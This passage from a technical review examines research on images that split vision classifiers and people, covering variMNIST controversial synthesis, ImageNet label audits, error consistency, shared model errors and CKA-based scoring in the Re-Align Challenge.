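Wei and colleagues also generated images without using what the diffusion model had learned about digits, and these were full of noise. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the generator, rather than the choice of classifiers, made the other images legible.

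### Split, one-sided or neither

In the main experiment, 400 people saw these images and pressed a button from 0 to 9 for each. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who misread too many of the ordinary MNIST digits mixed in as checks. They published the remaining data as the variMNIST dataset, which has 116,715 trials from 246 participants on 19,943 images.

They sorted the outcomes by the shares of people, p1 and p2, who chose each of the two target digits:

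- Success means that p1 + p2 is at least 80% and the smaller of the two is at least 10%.
- Bias means that p1 + p2 is at least 80% but the smaller share is below 10%.
- Failure means that p1 + p2 is below 80%.

For controversial guidance, these outcomes correspond fairly well to different explanations for a disagreement. A success may be an ambiguous image. In a case of bias, nearly everyone sees the digit that one classifier named, so the other classifier has made an error. In a failure, many people chose neither target. There was no button for "not a digit", so failures can include illegible images on which people guessed.

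Close to 80% of the images were classed as either success or bias. Controversial guidance had a higher success rate than uncertainty guidance and a similar rate of bias, so it must also have failed less often. Images on which two confident classifiers disagreed were therefore more likely to divide people than images on which one classifier was uncertain. Controversial guidance was still far from reliable. People's answers were unanimous or nearly so for about half of all the images, and the success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, for 1 and 2, and for 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, for 2 and 9, and for 7 and 8. There are apparently few shapes in between a 7 and an 8, unlike a 4 and a 9.

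The results also depended on which classifiers were paired. VGG and CORNet, two convolutional networks, had the highest success rate and the lowest rate of bias of any pair. Bias was relatively common when either was paired with one of the other three classifiers. Across all the conflicts, people chose VGG's or CORNet's digit nearly 60% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the transformer and for a plain multi-layer network, and 20% for logistic regression. So disagreements tended to point to an ambiguous digit when both classifiers resembled people, and to expose the weaker model when only one did. Test accuracy would have been little help in telling the classifiers apart in advance, since the multi-layer network scored 98.3% on MNIST and VGG scored 98.2%.

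Each image received slightly under six answers on average, so the result for any one image is less reliable than the totals over thousands of images. With six answers, an image counts as a success if five people see a 3 and one sees a 7, though that one person may have pressed the wrong button. The checks allowed for some carelessness, since a participant could misread three of ten ordinary digits and stay in the dataset. Six answers can also miss ambiguity. If 10% of all people would read an image as a 7 and the rest as a 3, six people would still all answer 3 about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

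In a smaller test with images in nine broad ImageNet categories, people were easier to divide than they had been with digits. The pairs with the most successes included bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty guidance to faces in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, a follow-up with the same main title. They tried to generate expressions between two emotions, such as anger and fear, and showed 1,678 images to 66 people. The success and bias rates again added up to nearly 80%, but the match with the earlier figure is partly a coincidence, because the follow-up required the two target emotions to attract only 60% of the answers between them. Its standard for success was stricter, with each emotion needing more than 25%.

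### One network's doubt and people's doubt

Wei and colleagues hypothesized that networks and people have similar boundaries between classes, so an image near a network's boundary should also be hard for people. They tested this by comparing the entropy of a network's probabilities with the entropy of people's answers. Entropy is zero when all the probability, or all the answers, go to one digit, and it grows as they spread out. For VGG, the rank correlation between the two entropies was 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers to other variMNIST images.

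The first figure is poor support for the hypothesis. Before VGG learned from human answers, its uncertainty was almost no help in predicting which images would divide people. This is probably partly because of how the images were selected. For the roughly 4,000 images that set VGG against another classifier, the filter required VGG to be more than 90% sure, so its entropy was low even where people were split. The second figure shows that a network of this kind can represent human uncertainty, but it learned to do so from people's answers, not from the single correct labels that MNIST provides.

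In the last experiment, eighteen people each labelled about 500 images, and Wei and colleagues adapted a network to each person's answers. They then made new controversial images for pairs of people, using the two personal networks as the opposing classifiers, and showed them to the same two people. Compared with variMNIST, the share of images on which the two people chose different target digits rose by 3 percentage points. Among the images that split them, the share on which each person chose the digit their own network had predicted rose by 12 points. Both effects are modest. Unlike ordinary classifiers, though, the two networks differ partly because the two people do, so their disagreement is directly connected to human disagreement.

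### What the image generator contributes

Hardly any of the possible MNIST-sized images look like a digit. A search through all of them usually found images that made two discriminative classifiers disagree but looked nothing like a digit. A diffusion model confines the search to digit-like images, so any disagreement has to occur on something that people can read. That makes ambiguity possible, but not likely for every pair of classes or models.

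Reznik and colleagues also searched for images using BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Their program looked for pictures on which four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers would disagree, with target classes such as "lion", "tailed frog" and "garbage truck". It adjusted 128 numbers that control the details of the picture and two that set the mixture of the target classes, starting from an equal mixture. Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 images, ten people per image, by choosing between the two target classes and stating how sure they were.

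People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices on only 49% to 51% of the images made to target them. As with the reward models and their forced-choice judge, the average of these four figures has to be about 50%. One classifier could still have done far better than the rest, but none did. Reznik and colleagues found in simulations that a classifier with human-like boundaries would have reached 85% to 88%. Even on images where all ten people agreed, each classifier was right about half the time, so there is one model error in each of those images.

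Participants could not answer "both" or "neither", so some of this agreement may be shallow. Ten people can agree that a shape looks more like a frog than a truck even if none of them thinks it looks much like a frog. Reznik and colleagues call some of the shapes ambiguous or difficult to describe. However, the pattern was the same for the answers that participants marked as certain.

The errors were also partly specific to the classifiers under attack. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers, not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81% of the time.

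These images divided people less than the work of Wei and colleagues might suggest, for at least two reasons. Many of the target classes, such as a frog and a garbage truck, have even less in common than a 7 and an 8. The studies also use different criteria. An image that nine people call a frog and one calls a truck counts as strong agreement for Reznik and colleagues, but would count as a success under the criteria of Wei and colleagues.

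Using a generator makes it harder to tell where the features of an image come from. Golan and colleagues searched from noise, so they could trace anything recognisable in an image to the models, while the strokes in a variMNIST image come from the diffusion model and the surrogate as well as the classifiers. If people disagree about whether an image shows a 4 or a 9, the classifiers may have led the search to a boundary that people share, or the generator may draw many such digits anyway. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) has a similar problem with pictures that blend two concepts. People and classifiers switched from one concept to the other at different points along the blend, and the paper leaves open whether this is due to the classifiers' training or to the statistics of the generated images. For variMNIST, showing people digits that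 the same generator drew without guidance from classifiers would help separate the two explanations.

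## ImageNet images that many classifiers dispute, and images they get wrong together

The MAD competition compared classifiers in pairs on unlabelled photographs. Cheung and colleagues instead compared 1,355 vision models all together, ranging in accuracy from AlexNet (2012) to EVA-02 (2023). They searched two existing test sets for the images on which the models agreed least. One was ImageNet's validation set, whose labels several groups have audited. Those audits help identify the kinds of images that divide classifiers and the kinds they all get wrong.

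### Agreement among 1,355 models

For each image, Cheung and colleagues counted how many models gave each label and computed

p(i) = (Σ T(i, j)² − n) / (n(n − 1))

T(i, j) is the number of models that gave image i the label j, the sum runs over all labels, and n is the number of models. The formula comes from Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among many raters. The formula gives the share of model pairs that assign the image the same label, so it equals 1 when every model agrees and 0 when no two do.

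Ten models form 45 pairs, and three ways of splitting them give these values:

- 10–0: (100 − 10) / 90 = 1.
- 7–3: (49 + 9 − 10) / 90 ≈ 0.53. Of the 45 pairs, 21 agree on the first label and 3 on the second.
- 5–5: (25 + 25 − 10) / 90 ≈ 0.44.

An even split between two labels scores only a little lower than a clear majority, and a much lower score requires answers spread over more labels. If five of ten models agree and the other five each give a different label, the score is 0.22. With 1,355 models, a two-way split can't score below about 0.5. A photograph that half the models call "desk" and half call "monitor" therefore ranks as less disputed than one that draws twenty different answers. The lowest-scoring images probably show crowded scenes, or things that most of the models failed to recognise. The score also doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a 7–3 split scores the same whether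 the seven or the three are right.

Cheung and colleagues took the 1,000 ImageNet images on which models agreed least, and another 1,000 from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured agreement within each group. At every level of accuracy, the models agreed less on these images than on the whole test set.

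Some of this gap was inevitable, because the researchers had picked the images for low agreement. But models of similar accuracy also disagreed with each other, so the low agreement did not come only from weak models differing from strong ones. In ObjectNet, some images remained heavily disputed in every group.

More accurate models still have to agree more often overall, because the share of images on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of images, and two with 70% accuracy on at least 40%. Accuracy here is measured against the recorded labels, including wrong ones, so two models can also agree more often by learning the same mistake from the dataset.

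Cheung and colleagues wanted images that could distinguish between rival models of biological vision, but they don't report testing the 1,000 images on people.

### A controversy score

*Consensus vs. Controversy*, a 2026 conference paper by Minhyeok Lee, describes a smaller search with twelve models, drawn from convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks made only of fully connected layers. Lee reports a "Controversy Score" of 4.46 for ImageNet's validation images, meaning the most controversial images show about 4.5 times as much disagreement as the least controversial. According to the abstract, the most controversial 10% of images account for most of the disagreement between architectures.

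According to the paper's supplement, Lee scores every image for disagreement, sorts the images by score, and divides the mean score of the top group by that of the bottom group. This ratio has to be above 1 unless all images score the same. If the scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth would average 0.95 and the bottom tenth 0.05, for a ratio of 19, even though the images in the two groups would not differ in any other way. The ratio of 4.46 therefore measures how widely the scores vary and isn't evidence that controversial images are a distinct kind.

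Lee's main measure is the standard deviation, across the twelve models, of the probability that each gives to its own top label, whatever that label is, so it does not measure disagreement about labels. If six models predict "desk" at 0.9 and six predict "monitor" at 0.9, the measure is zero. If all twelve predict "lakeshore", six at 0.95 and six at 0.40, it is 0.275. In practice the two kinds of disagreement probably occur together, since models may also give different labels to an image on which some of them have low confidence. The supplement also defines a measure based on the labels themselves. With that measure the ratio would be undefined, because all twelve models are correct on 56.4% of the images and the bottom group's mean would therefore be zero.

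Better evidence comes from a measure that was not used to sort the images. Lee found that at least one of the twelve models gave the recorded label for 98.6% of the consensus images and 89.7% of the controversial ones. Images on which the models' confidence varies therefore tend to be harder to classify or to have worse labels.

The supplement also puts the share of controversial images that all twelve models get wrong at only 1.0%. That conflicts with the 89.7% on which at least one model is right, which leaves 10.3% that all twelve get wrong. The two figures fit if the 1.0% is a share of all 50,000 images and the controversial group is a tenth of them. Lee also reports that every model is correct on 9.7% of consensus images, which on the same reading would be about 97% of that group. Lee concludes that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean an image is easy, but the corrected figure would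 mean that it nearly always does.

The claim about the top 10% is doubtful too. At least one model is right and another wrong on 36.3% of the images, so the top tenth can contain at most 28% of the images with a disputed label. The top tenth could still hold most of the disagreement if far more of the models disagree on its images than on the others. To measure concentration, Lee divides the rate at which two families disagree on controversial images by their overall disagreement rate, then by the controversial images' share of the dataset. In the supplement, any value above 1 counts as a sign of concentration. But if two families disagreed equally often everywhere, a group containing 10% of the images would score 10.

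Lee suggests that controversy mainly reflects "legitimate perceptual ambiguity" rather than bad labels, because few controversial images were among the 2,271 that the study flagged as possible label errors. But the study flagged an image only if at least 80% of the models agreed on a different label, so a heavily disputed image could hardly qualify even if its label was wrong. People would have to inspect the controversial images to determine whether they are ambiguous or mislabeled.

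### What people found in the labels

An ImageNet label can fail in several ways. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples of a plainly wrong label (a warplane labelled "projectile"), a scene with several objects but only one label (a shovel with a tent beside it), a label from a similar class (a notebook computer labelled "desktop") and a label that is too broad (an agaric labelled "mushroom"). These types overlap, and a water bottle labelled "water jug" appears both as a wrong label and as a problem of broader and narrower classes.

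Audits have found more of these problems over time, and since the photographs are the same, the rise comes from the auditing. An automatic method from 2021 estimated that around 6% of the validation images had label errors, half the rate that Volkov and colleagues found in 2026. Estimates of how many images have several correct labels were also lower in 2020 and 2021.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two human audits of the whole validation set label by label. These are ReaL, from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and the newer relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. After excluding images on which annotators were unsure, Guo counts 15.7% of the labels as wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to the newer audit. The two audits agree on whether the label is wrong for 86% of images. But of the 9,858 labels marked wrong in at least one audit, only 3,008, less than a third, are marked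 wrong in both.

Part of the reason is that the two teams used different procedures. ReaL's raters judged only classes that models had proposed, and for 6% of images they rejected every proposal. The newer team drew a box around any object that stood out. Careful people can therefore disagree about whether a label is wrong, and the percentages below depend on whose judgement one uses. Both teams also count a label as correct if it names any object in the scene, and they accept either name for classes that mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Neither team reports how many mistakes such overlapping classes cause.

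As models improve, wrong labels in the dataset account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Guo finds a wrong label on 18% of the images that AlexNet misses and on 42% of those that the most accurate of 66 classifiers misses. This is largely expected, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same. Guo also cites a 2022 review by Vasudevan and colleagues, which concluded that roughly half of top models' remaining errors were not real mistakes.

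Wrong class labels are much rarer in datasets where annotators mark every object separately. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated COCO, where each object has its own box and label. They found 16,219 objects missing from the original annotations, equal to 44% of the original total, but only 254 with the wrong class (0.7%). COCO has 80 broad classes and ImageNet has 1,000, many of them narrow, which must account for some of the difference. A box also shows which object the label refers to.

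### Disputed images and mislabelled images

Most audits treat labels and model behaviour separately. Guo combines them by counting how many of 66 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet labels, miss the recorded label on each image. Guo reports how many images are missed by at least 40, at least 50 and all 66 classifiers, and subtracting each total from the one before it gives the groups in this table. The percentages in the first three rows are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

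| Classifiers that miss the recorded label | Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 42,697 | about 6–7% |
| 40 to 49 | 1,568 | about 23% |
| 50 to 65 | 3,843 | about 33% |
| all 66 | 1,892 | 61% |

The two middle rows contain only disputed images, because at least one classifier gave the recorded label and at least 40 gave something else. About 30% of these 5,411 images have a wrong label, nearly three times the rate for the whole set. No other audit comes closer to comparing label errors with disagreement, but the comparison is still indirect. Guo counts how many models miss the label, not how their answers differ from each other, and the first row mixes images that no model missed with images that a smaller number missed.

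The last row covers the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong according to the ImageNet labels. Of these, 61% have a wrong label (69% according to ReaL), and another 26% have a correct label but show several objects. On 71% of them, at least one classifier's prediction matches something that the annotators found in the picture, much as two MAD competitors could both be right about different objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognises.

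An earlier study, *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), compared eleven very different models on ImageNet. It called an image "trivial" if at least ten of the models got it right and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. It found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, so only the remaining 42.5% could separate the models. The study concluded that label errors had a minor influence on the impossible group, relying on the automatic method that finds errors in about 6% of images. Guo's group of images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong is also 11.5% of the set, but people found wrong labels on 42% of those images. The two studies used different models, so their groups won't contain exactly the same images, but the automatic method probably missed many label errors.

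Meding and colleagues asked people about the images, and Guo's audit of labels can't replace those answers. Eight observers looked at 100 images from each of the three groups and said how many categories of object each image contained, whether one category was the main one, and whether anything about the presentation was odd. After the researchers removed suspected label errors, the models' mean accuracy was 0.64 on images with a clear main category and 0.37 on images without one. It was 0.61 on images with a normal presentation and 0.34 on images with a very odd one.

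These effects are moderate, and Meding and colleagues say that no single factor explains the three groups. They also found that label ambiguity was not the main reason images fell into the disputed middle group. When a scene contained several objects, the models were more likely to split, and also more likely to all miss the recorded label. The shared misses make sense if the photographer's subject is obvious but the label names something else.

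Disagreement among small models can predict which images larger models will get wrong. In *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models* (2023), Albiero, Mehta and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network three times. Throughout training, they averaged the three versions' probabilities for each image and took the entropy of that average. They then averaged these entropies to give each image a single score. All 18 other networks they tested, some much larger, made more errors on images with higher scores.

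The score doesn't distinguish uncertainty within each network from disagreement between networks. Two networks that each split their probability evenly between "lake" and "sea" produce the same average as two where one is confident in "lake" and the other in "sea". Albiero and colleagues also measured errors against ImageNet's recorded labels, so some of the errors they predicted may have been mistakes in the labels.

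### The same wrong answer

Shared errors, which a search for disagreement can't find, can be very common. Wang and colleagues mention that VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong label to 3,149 ImageNet-A photographs, which is 42% of the collection. If the two networks had picked wrong labels at random from the collection's 200 classes, they would have agreed on about 38 photographs.

ImageNet-A is an extreme case by design. It contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, from which people selected clear pictures of single objects. ResNet34 is a smaller version of the same network, so it should fail on many of them too, and VGG16BN learned from the same training images as ResNet-50. A few of the shared errors may also be label errors. Guo asked one annotator to check 200 of the photographs, and the annotator reached a decision on 140 and rejected the label on 10% of those.

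Classifiers have also become much better at labeling these images. On a sample of 600 photographs from ImageNet-A, the best of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested matches the label 91.5% of the time. Adding that classifier to a reference set with VGG16BN and ResNet34 would turn most of the 3,149 errors those two share into disagreements, and a search for disagreement would then find them. Even when a group of models agrees on an image, adding a better model, or just a different one, can create disagreement.

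Counting shared failures is not enough to show that two models are alike, because any two models will fail together sometimes. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency, which corrects for this. It compares the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, with the share expected from their accuracies p1 and p2 if their errors were independent:

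c_exp = p1 p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two classifiers that are each right on 80 of 100 images would by chance both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so c_exp is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 75 and both wrong on 15, c_obs is 0.90 and κ = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

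Error consistency counts shared successes as much as shared failures. The name mentions only errors because accurate models get most images right, which makes their few errors more informative. The measure also ignores which wrong answers the models gave. If one model calls a bat "bird" and the other calls it "umbrella", they count as consistent, although a search for disagreement would find the image. High error consistency therefore shows that models tend to get the same images wrong, but not that they give the same wrong answers. Lee measures the probability that two models give the same wrong label when both are wrong, and finds it higher within a family of architectures than between families.

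Meding and colleagues found error consistencies of around 0.7 between networks that differed in design, training procedure or random seed. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the hardware. When they removed the trivial and impossible images, many of the values dropped close to zero, and they concluded that these images had masked real differences between the models.

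Some of that drop comes from the selection, though Meding and colleagues argue that the drop is not a trivial consequence of it. With only two models, removing every image on which both are right or both are wrong would leave only disagreements, and κ could not be above zero. With eleven models the effect is weaker but still lowers κ. As with Lee's ratio, the researchers chose the images by how the models behaved and then measured that behaviour on the same images.

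### Shared errors in newer models

Newer models also do poorly on the images that older ones get wrong. Guo tested 36 classifiers that had not been used to select the hard images, most of them trained to match images with text and the rest pre-trained on very large collections. Their average accuracy was 79% on the whole validation set, but 7% on the 1,892 images that all 66 older classifiers miss. Wrong labels account for most of this drop, since 63% of the newer models' errors on those images are on mislabeled ones. Both human audits confirm a correct label and a single object for just 41 of the 1,892. On those 41, the newer models averaged 25%, and the best reached 49%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the older networks' real weaknesses persist in models trained quite differently.

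Volkov and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They paired GPT-5.4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, with SigLIP2-g, a model trained to match images with text, because earlier work had found that the two models' errors were uncorrelated. Even so, when both gave an ImageNet image the same label, the relabelling contradicted them 4.7% of the time.

The same two models agree on 3,541 of the photographs in ImageNet-A, and their shared answer contradicts the recorded label on about 524 of them (14.8%). On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the pair's shared answers are wrong only 2.6% of the time. At that rate they would share 91 errors on ImageNet-A, so Volkov and colleagues attribute the other 433 to bad labels and estimate that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A is mislabelled. The estimate assumes that the two models share errors no more often on ImageNet-A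 than on ordinary photographs, which seems unlikely for images chosen because they fool classifiers. Guo's annotator found a rate of 10%, so the estimate may well be about right, but agreement between models can't by itself distinguish a bad label from a mistake both models make.

Classifiers can also share the dataset's errors. Guo's figures imply that a typical ImageNet classifier reproduces the recorded label on nearly half of the images where the newer audit calls that label wrong. Some of those labels are defensible, since ReaL's raters accepted 2,402 of the 5,410 that the newer audit rejects. The rest suggest that networks learn the habits of the people who labelled the training images. If EVA-02 gives the wrong species for a snake because the training labels do, it agrees with both the other networks and the recorded label, so neither a search for disagreement nor an accuracy test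 will reveal the error. Learning these habits would also explain why correcting the labels raises GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and EVA-02's by only 0.05. EVA-02's gains on images where it had been right are almost cancelled by its losses on images where it had matched a bad label.

Models can also fail together because people don't agree on an answer. Guo tested six multimodal models on 50,000 questions from VQA v2, where ten people answered each question about an image and the most common answer became the official one. Fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer for 19% of all the questions, compared with 66% of the questions that all six models missed. The scoring explains part of this difference, since a model can easily miss an answer that most people didn't give either.

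## The Re-Align Challenge: choosing 1,000 images that make models' internal features diverge

The Red Team track of the 2026 Re-Align Challenge compared models' features, whereas the searches described so far mostly compared their answers. Entrants chose 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set or from ObjectNet, trying to make about 141 vision models arrange those images as differently as possible in their feature spaces. The score, which did not use labels, was 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of models, so a higher score meant less similar features.

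Re-Align also ran a Blue Team track, in which entrants chose 20 of the models and tried to make their features as similar as possible. One team won both tracks. According to the organisers' announcement of results, Red Teams made 90 attempts and Blue Teams 81, and five reports on methods were good enough to publish.

### How CKA compares two models

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Features are awkward to compare directly. The models in the challenge produce between 256 and 3,072 of them per image, and the tenth feature of one model need have nothing to do with the tenth feature of another. CKA therefore compares which images have similar features in each model. The calculation has four steps:

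1. Run model A on all n images and record its features for each one.
2. Build the Gram matrix K, a table with n rows and n columns. The entry K(i, j) is the dot product of the features of images i and j, which means multiplying each feature of one image by the same feature of the other and adding up the products.
3. Centre the table. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. This removes whatever all the images have in common.
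4. Do the same for model B to get a table L, and compare the two centred tables entry by entry:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of images, including each image with itself. CKA is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other, and 0 if the products sum to 0. Rotating a model's features or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA.

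Suppose two models have two features each. In both, the first feature is 2 for a dog and −2 for a car. Model A's second feature is 1 for grass and −1 for snow, while model B's is 1 for a front view and −1 for a side view. There are four photographs:

- Photograph 1 shows a dog on grass from the front.
- Photograph 2 shows a dog on snow from the side.
- Photograph 3 shows a car on grass from the side.
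- Photograph 4 shows a car on snow from the front.

Photographs 1 and 2 have the features (2, 1) and (2, −1) in model A, so their entry in its Gram matrix is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The table gives all the entries after centring. Its last two columns are for a second set of photographs, in which dogs replace the two cars but the backgrounds and views stay the same.

| Pair of photographs | Dogs and cars, model A | Dogs and cars, model B | Dogs only, model A | Dogs only, model B |
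|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | −3 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −3 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Each with itself | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

For the dogs and cars, the products add up to 256 and the squares to 272 for each model, so CKA is 256 / 272 ≈ 0.94. For the dogs alone, the products add up to zero, so CKA is 0. Every dog has 2 as its first feature, which adds 4 to every entry, and centring removes that 4. Without centring, the four dogs would also have scored 0.94.

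Photographs 1 and 2 are in both sets, with exactly the same features, but one set scores 0.94 and the other 0. An individual image therefore has no CKA value. (For a set of one image, centring leaves a single zero and the formula becomes 0/0.)

Other measures give each image its own score. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the features of four vision transformers into a common space and measured how far each model placed an image from the models' shared position for it. Each score still depends partly on the other images, because they help determine the rotation.

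### What the organisers kept hidden

According to the rules, the organisers compute CKA on "a fixed set of held-out images" and score entries on "a fixed internal evaluation dataset". This makes sense for Blue Teams, who choose models without seeing the images. But Red Teams choose the images themselves, and it is unclear from the rules what is held out in their case.

Entrants differed in how they described the hidden part of the evaluation. Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, a report on another Red Team entry, refers to a "hidden split" of images to which a good selection should generalise. The winners treated the full pool of models as the unknown. They searched with a smaller reference set of models and expected their score to change when the organisers used all of them.

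The winners' description fits the results better. On 26 February 2026, Red Team scores ranged from 0.5544 in first place to 0.393 in 72nd. The scores could not have varied like this if the organisers had measured every entry with the same models on the same hidden images. Re-Align also published the list of models, with the layer to take features from and the preprocessing for each, and one Blue Team got 138 of the 141 to run.

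The rules also don't specify which version of CKA the organisers used, and the choice matters with only 1,000 images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that the standard version rises when features outnumber images, even if the features are random numbers. Two unrelated models with 2,048 random features each would have a CKA of about 0.67 on 1,000 images and 0.29 on 5,000, according to an approximate formula in the paper. Real models' features are correlated with each other, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

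A corrected version of CKA stays near zero for random features and can range from −1 to 1. *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection*, a Red Team report from Re-Align, used such a correction in its own calculations. Without knowing which version of CKA the organisers used, one can rank the entries by score, but a score of 0.55 doesn't mean 55% disagreement between models.

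### A thousand dogs

*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the winning entry published by Re-Align, uses only images of dogs and their wild relatives. It rejects the obvious plan of collecting strange and varied images, which would have included broad groups that the models agree on, as in the first half of the example above.

Their argument splits the features X into two parts, X = M + W. In M, every image has the average features of its class, and W contains each image's deviation from that average. The centred Gram matrix is then

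K = H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H

where multiplying by H on both sides does the centring. When the images come from several well-separated classes, the term with MMᵀ is much larger than the others. When they all come from one class, every row of M is the same and centring turns it into zero, leaving only HWWᵀH. In the example, M contains the 2s and −2s for dogs and cars, and W contains the backgrounds or the views.

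Another Blue Team's results fit this argument. In Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, a varied set of 20 models had an average CKA of 0.96 on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, but 0.75 on CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, and 0.68 in the challenge's own evaluation. CIFAR-100 images are also much smaller, so the number of classes was not the only difference.

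In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared an image model with a text model. They gave every image the caption of a different but similar image. CKA was 0.66, although two annotators both judged an estimated 61% of the new captions wrong. When they instead left 80% of the captions in place and shuffled the rest at random, CKA was only 0.46.

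They also calculated the exact contribution of each pair of items to CKA. Pairs with very similar captions, where at least one item is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, made up 1.7% of all pairs and contributed 0.26% of CKA. In a varied collection, CKA therefore contains little information about how models tell similar images apart. Restricting the set to one kind of thing gives those finer differences much more weight.

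The winners could not restrict their selection to a single ImageNet class, because each class has only 50 validation images. They used 118 dog breeds and 7 wild canids, such as wolves, for a total of 6,250 candidates (125 × 50). The algebra for one class applies only loosely here, because classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned to distinguish these 125 classes, so poodles and huskies can still form groups that the models agree about. The restriction removes the broad categories but keeps the breeds, although *Dogs aren't Cars*, the team's follow-up paper, describes it as removing "the categorical signal entirely".

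To choose 1,000 of the 6,250 photographs, the team used 25 models as a reference set:

1. They scored each image for how much its features diverged across the models and kept the top 5,000.
2. They started a set with the 200 highest-scoring images and kept adding whichever image lowered the average CKA most, until they had 1,000.
3. They improved the set by simulated annealing, a search that swaps one image at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.
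4. They finished with a local search that accepted only improvements.

The score for individual images removed only a fifth of the candidates. Most of the selection depended on how images affected the CKA of the whole set. The team planned three rounds of annealing with 200,000 attempted swaps in each, but the cluster kept interrupting the job, so they submitted the result of the first completed round.

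The high score is an artefact of the scoring to the extent that it comes from restricting the set to dogs. However, the models' features do differ on the dog photographs, and a varied set would have hidden those differences. The winners suggest that convolutional networks group dogs by texture and background, vision transformers by pose and outline, and models trained with text by the kind of scene. Earlier research makes this plausible, but their entry includes no test of it on the selected photographs.

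### A different reference set, a different score

Before the winning submission, the team tried a smaller reference set of 11 models, all of which received images cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. The challenge's models take images from 160 to 1,024 pixels wide. For the later version, the team added models that work at other resolutions.

| Reference set | Score on the reference set | Score in the challenge | Gap |
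|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, all at 224 pixels | 0.584 | 0.547 | 0.037 |
| 25 models, several resolutions | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.005 |

The first set of photographs scored better on the team's own measure but worse in the challenge. Some of its divergence was specific to those 11 models, or to showing them the dogs at 224 pixels. Eleven models form only 55 pairs, compared with 300 for 25 models and 9,870 for all 141, so a search using 11 models can more easily exploit the peculiarities of a few pairs.

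The team added resolutions and models together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. There are still good reasons to think resolution matters. A network that receives a photo of a dog at 160 pixels gets less detail of the fur than one that receives it at 1,024, and preprocessing can cut off different parts of the scene. The challenge score improved by only 0.007, but that was enough to beat the one rival entry that had scored higher than the team's earlier one.

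Resolution also affected the Blue Team track. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, by the same winning team, compares the models at two resolutions. At the first, a group of larger ResNet-type networks was the most alike, with an average CKA of 0.697, against 0.675 for a group of small convolutional networks. At the second, the small networks led, 0.649 to 0.631. They also led in the challenge itself, 0.759 to 0.736, and took first place.

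The small networks scored 0.759 in the challenge, well above the team's own estimates. The team attributes the difference to noise in the 5,000 images it had used. If the organisers used the standard version of CKA on fewer images, that could also have raised the score.

The team had expected vision transformers to be the most alike because they share the same basic mechanism, but a set of 20 transformers reached only 0.493 and 0.392 in the two comparisons. *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes the result to "capacity-forced convergence". It argues that a small network has no room to develop features of its own, so it learns little beyond the categories that any competent classifier needs.

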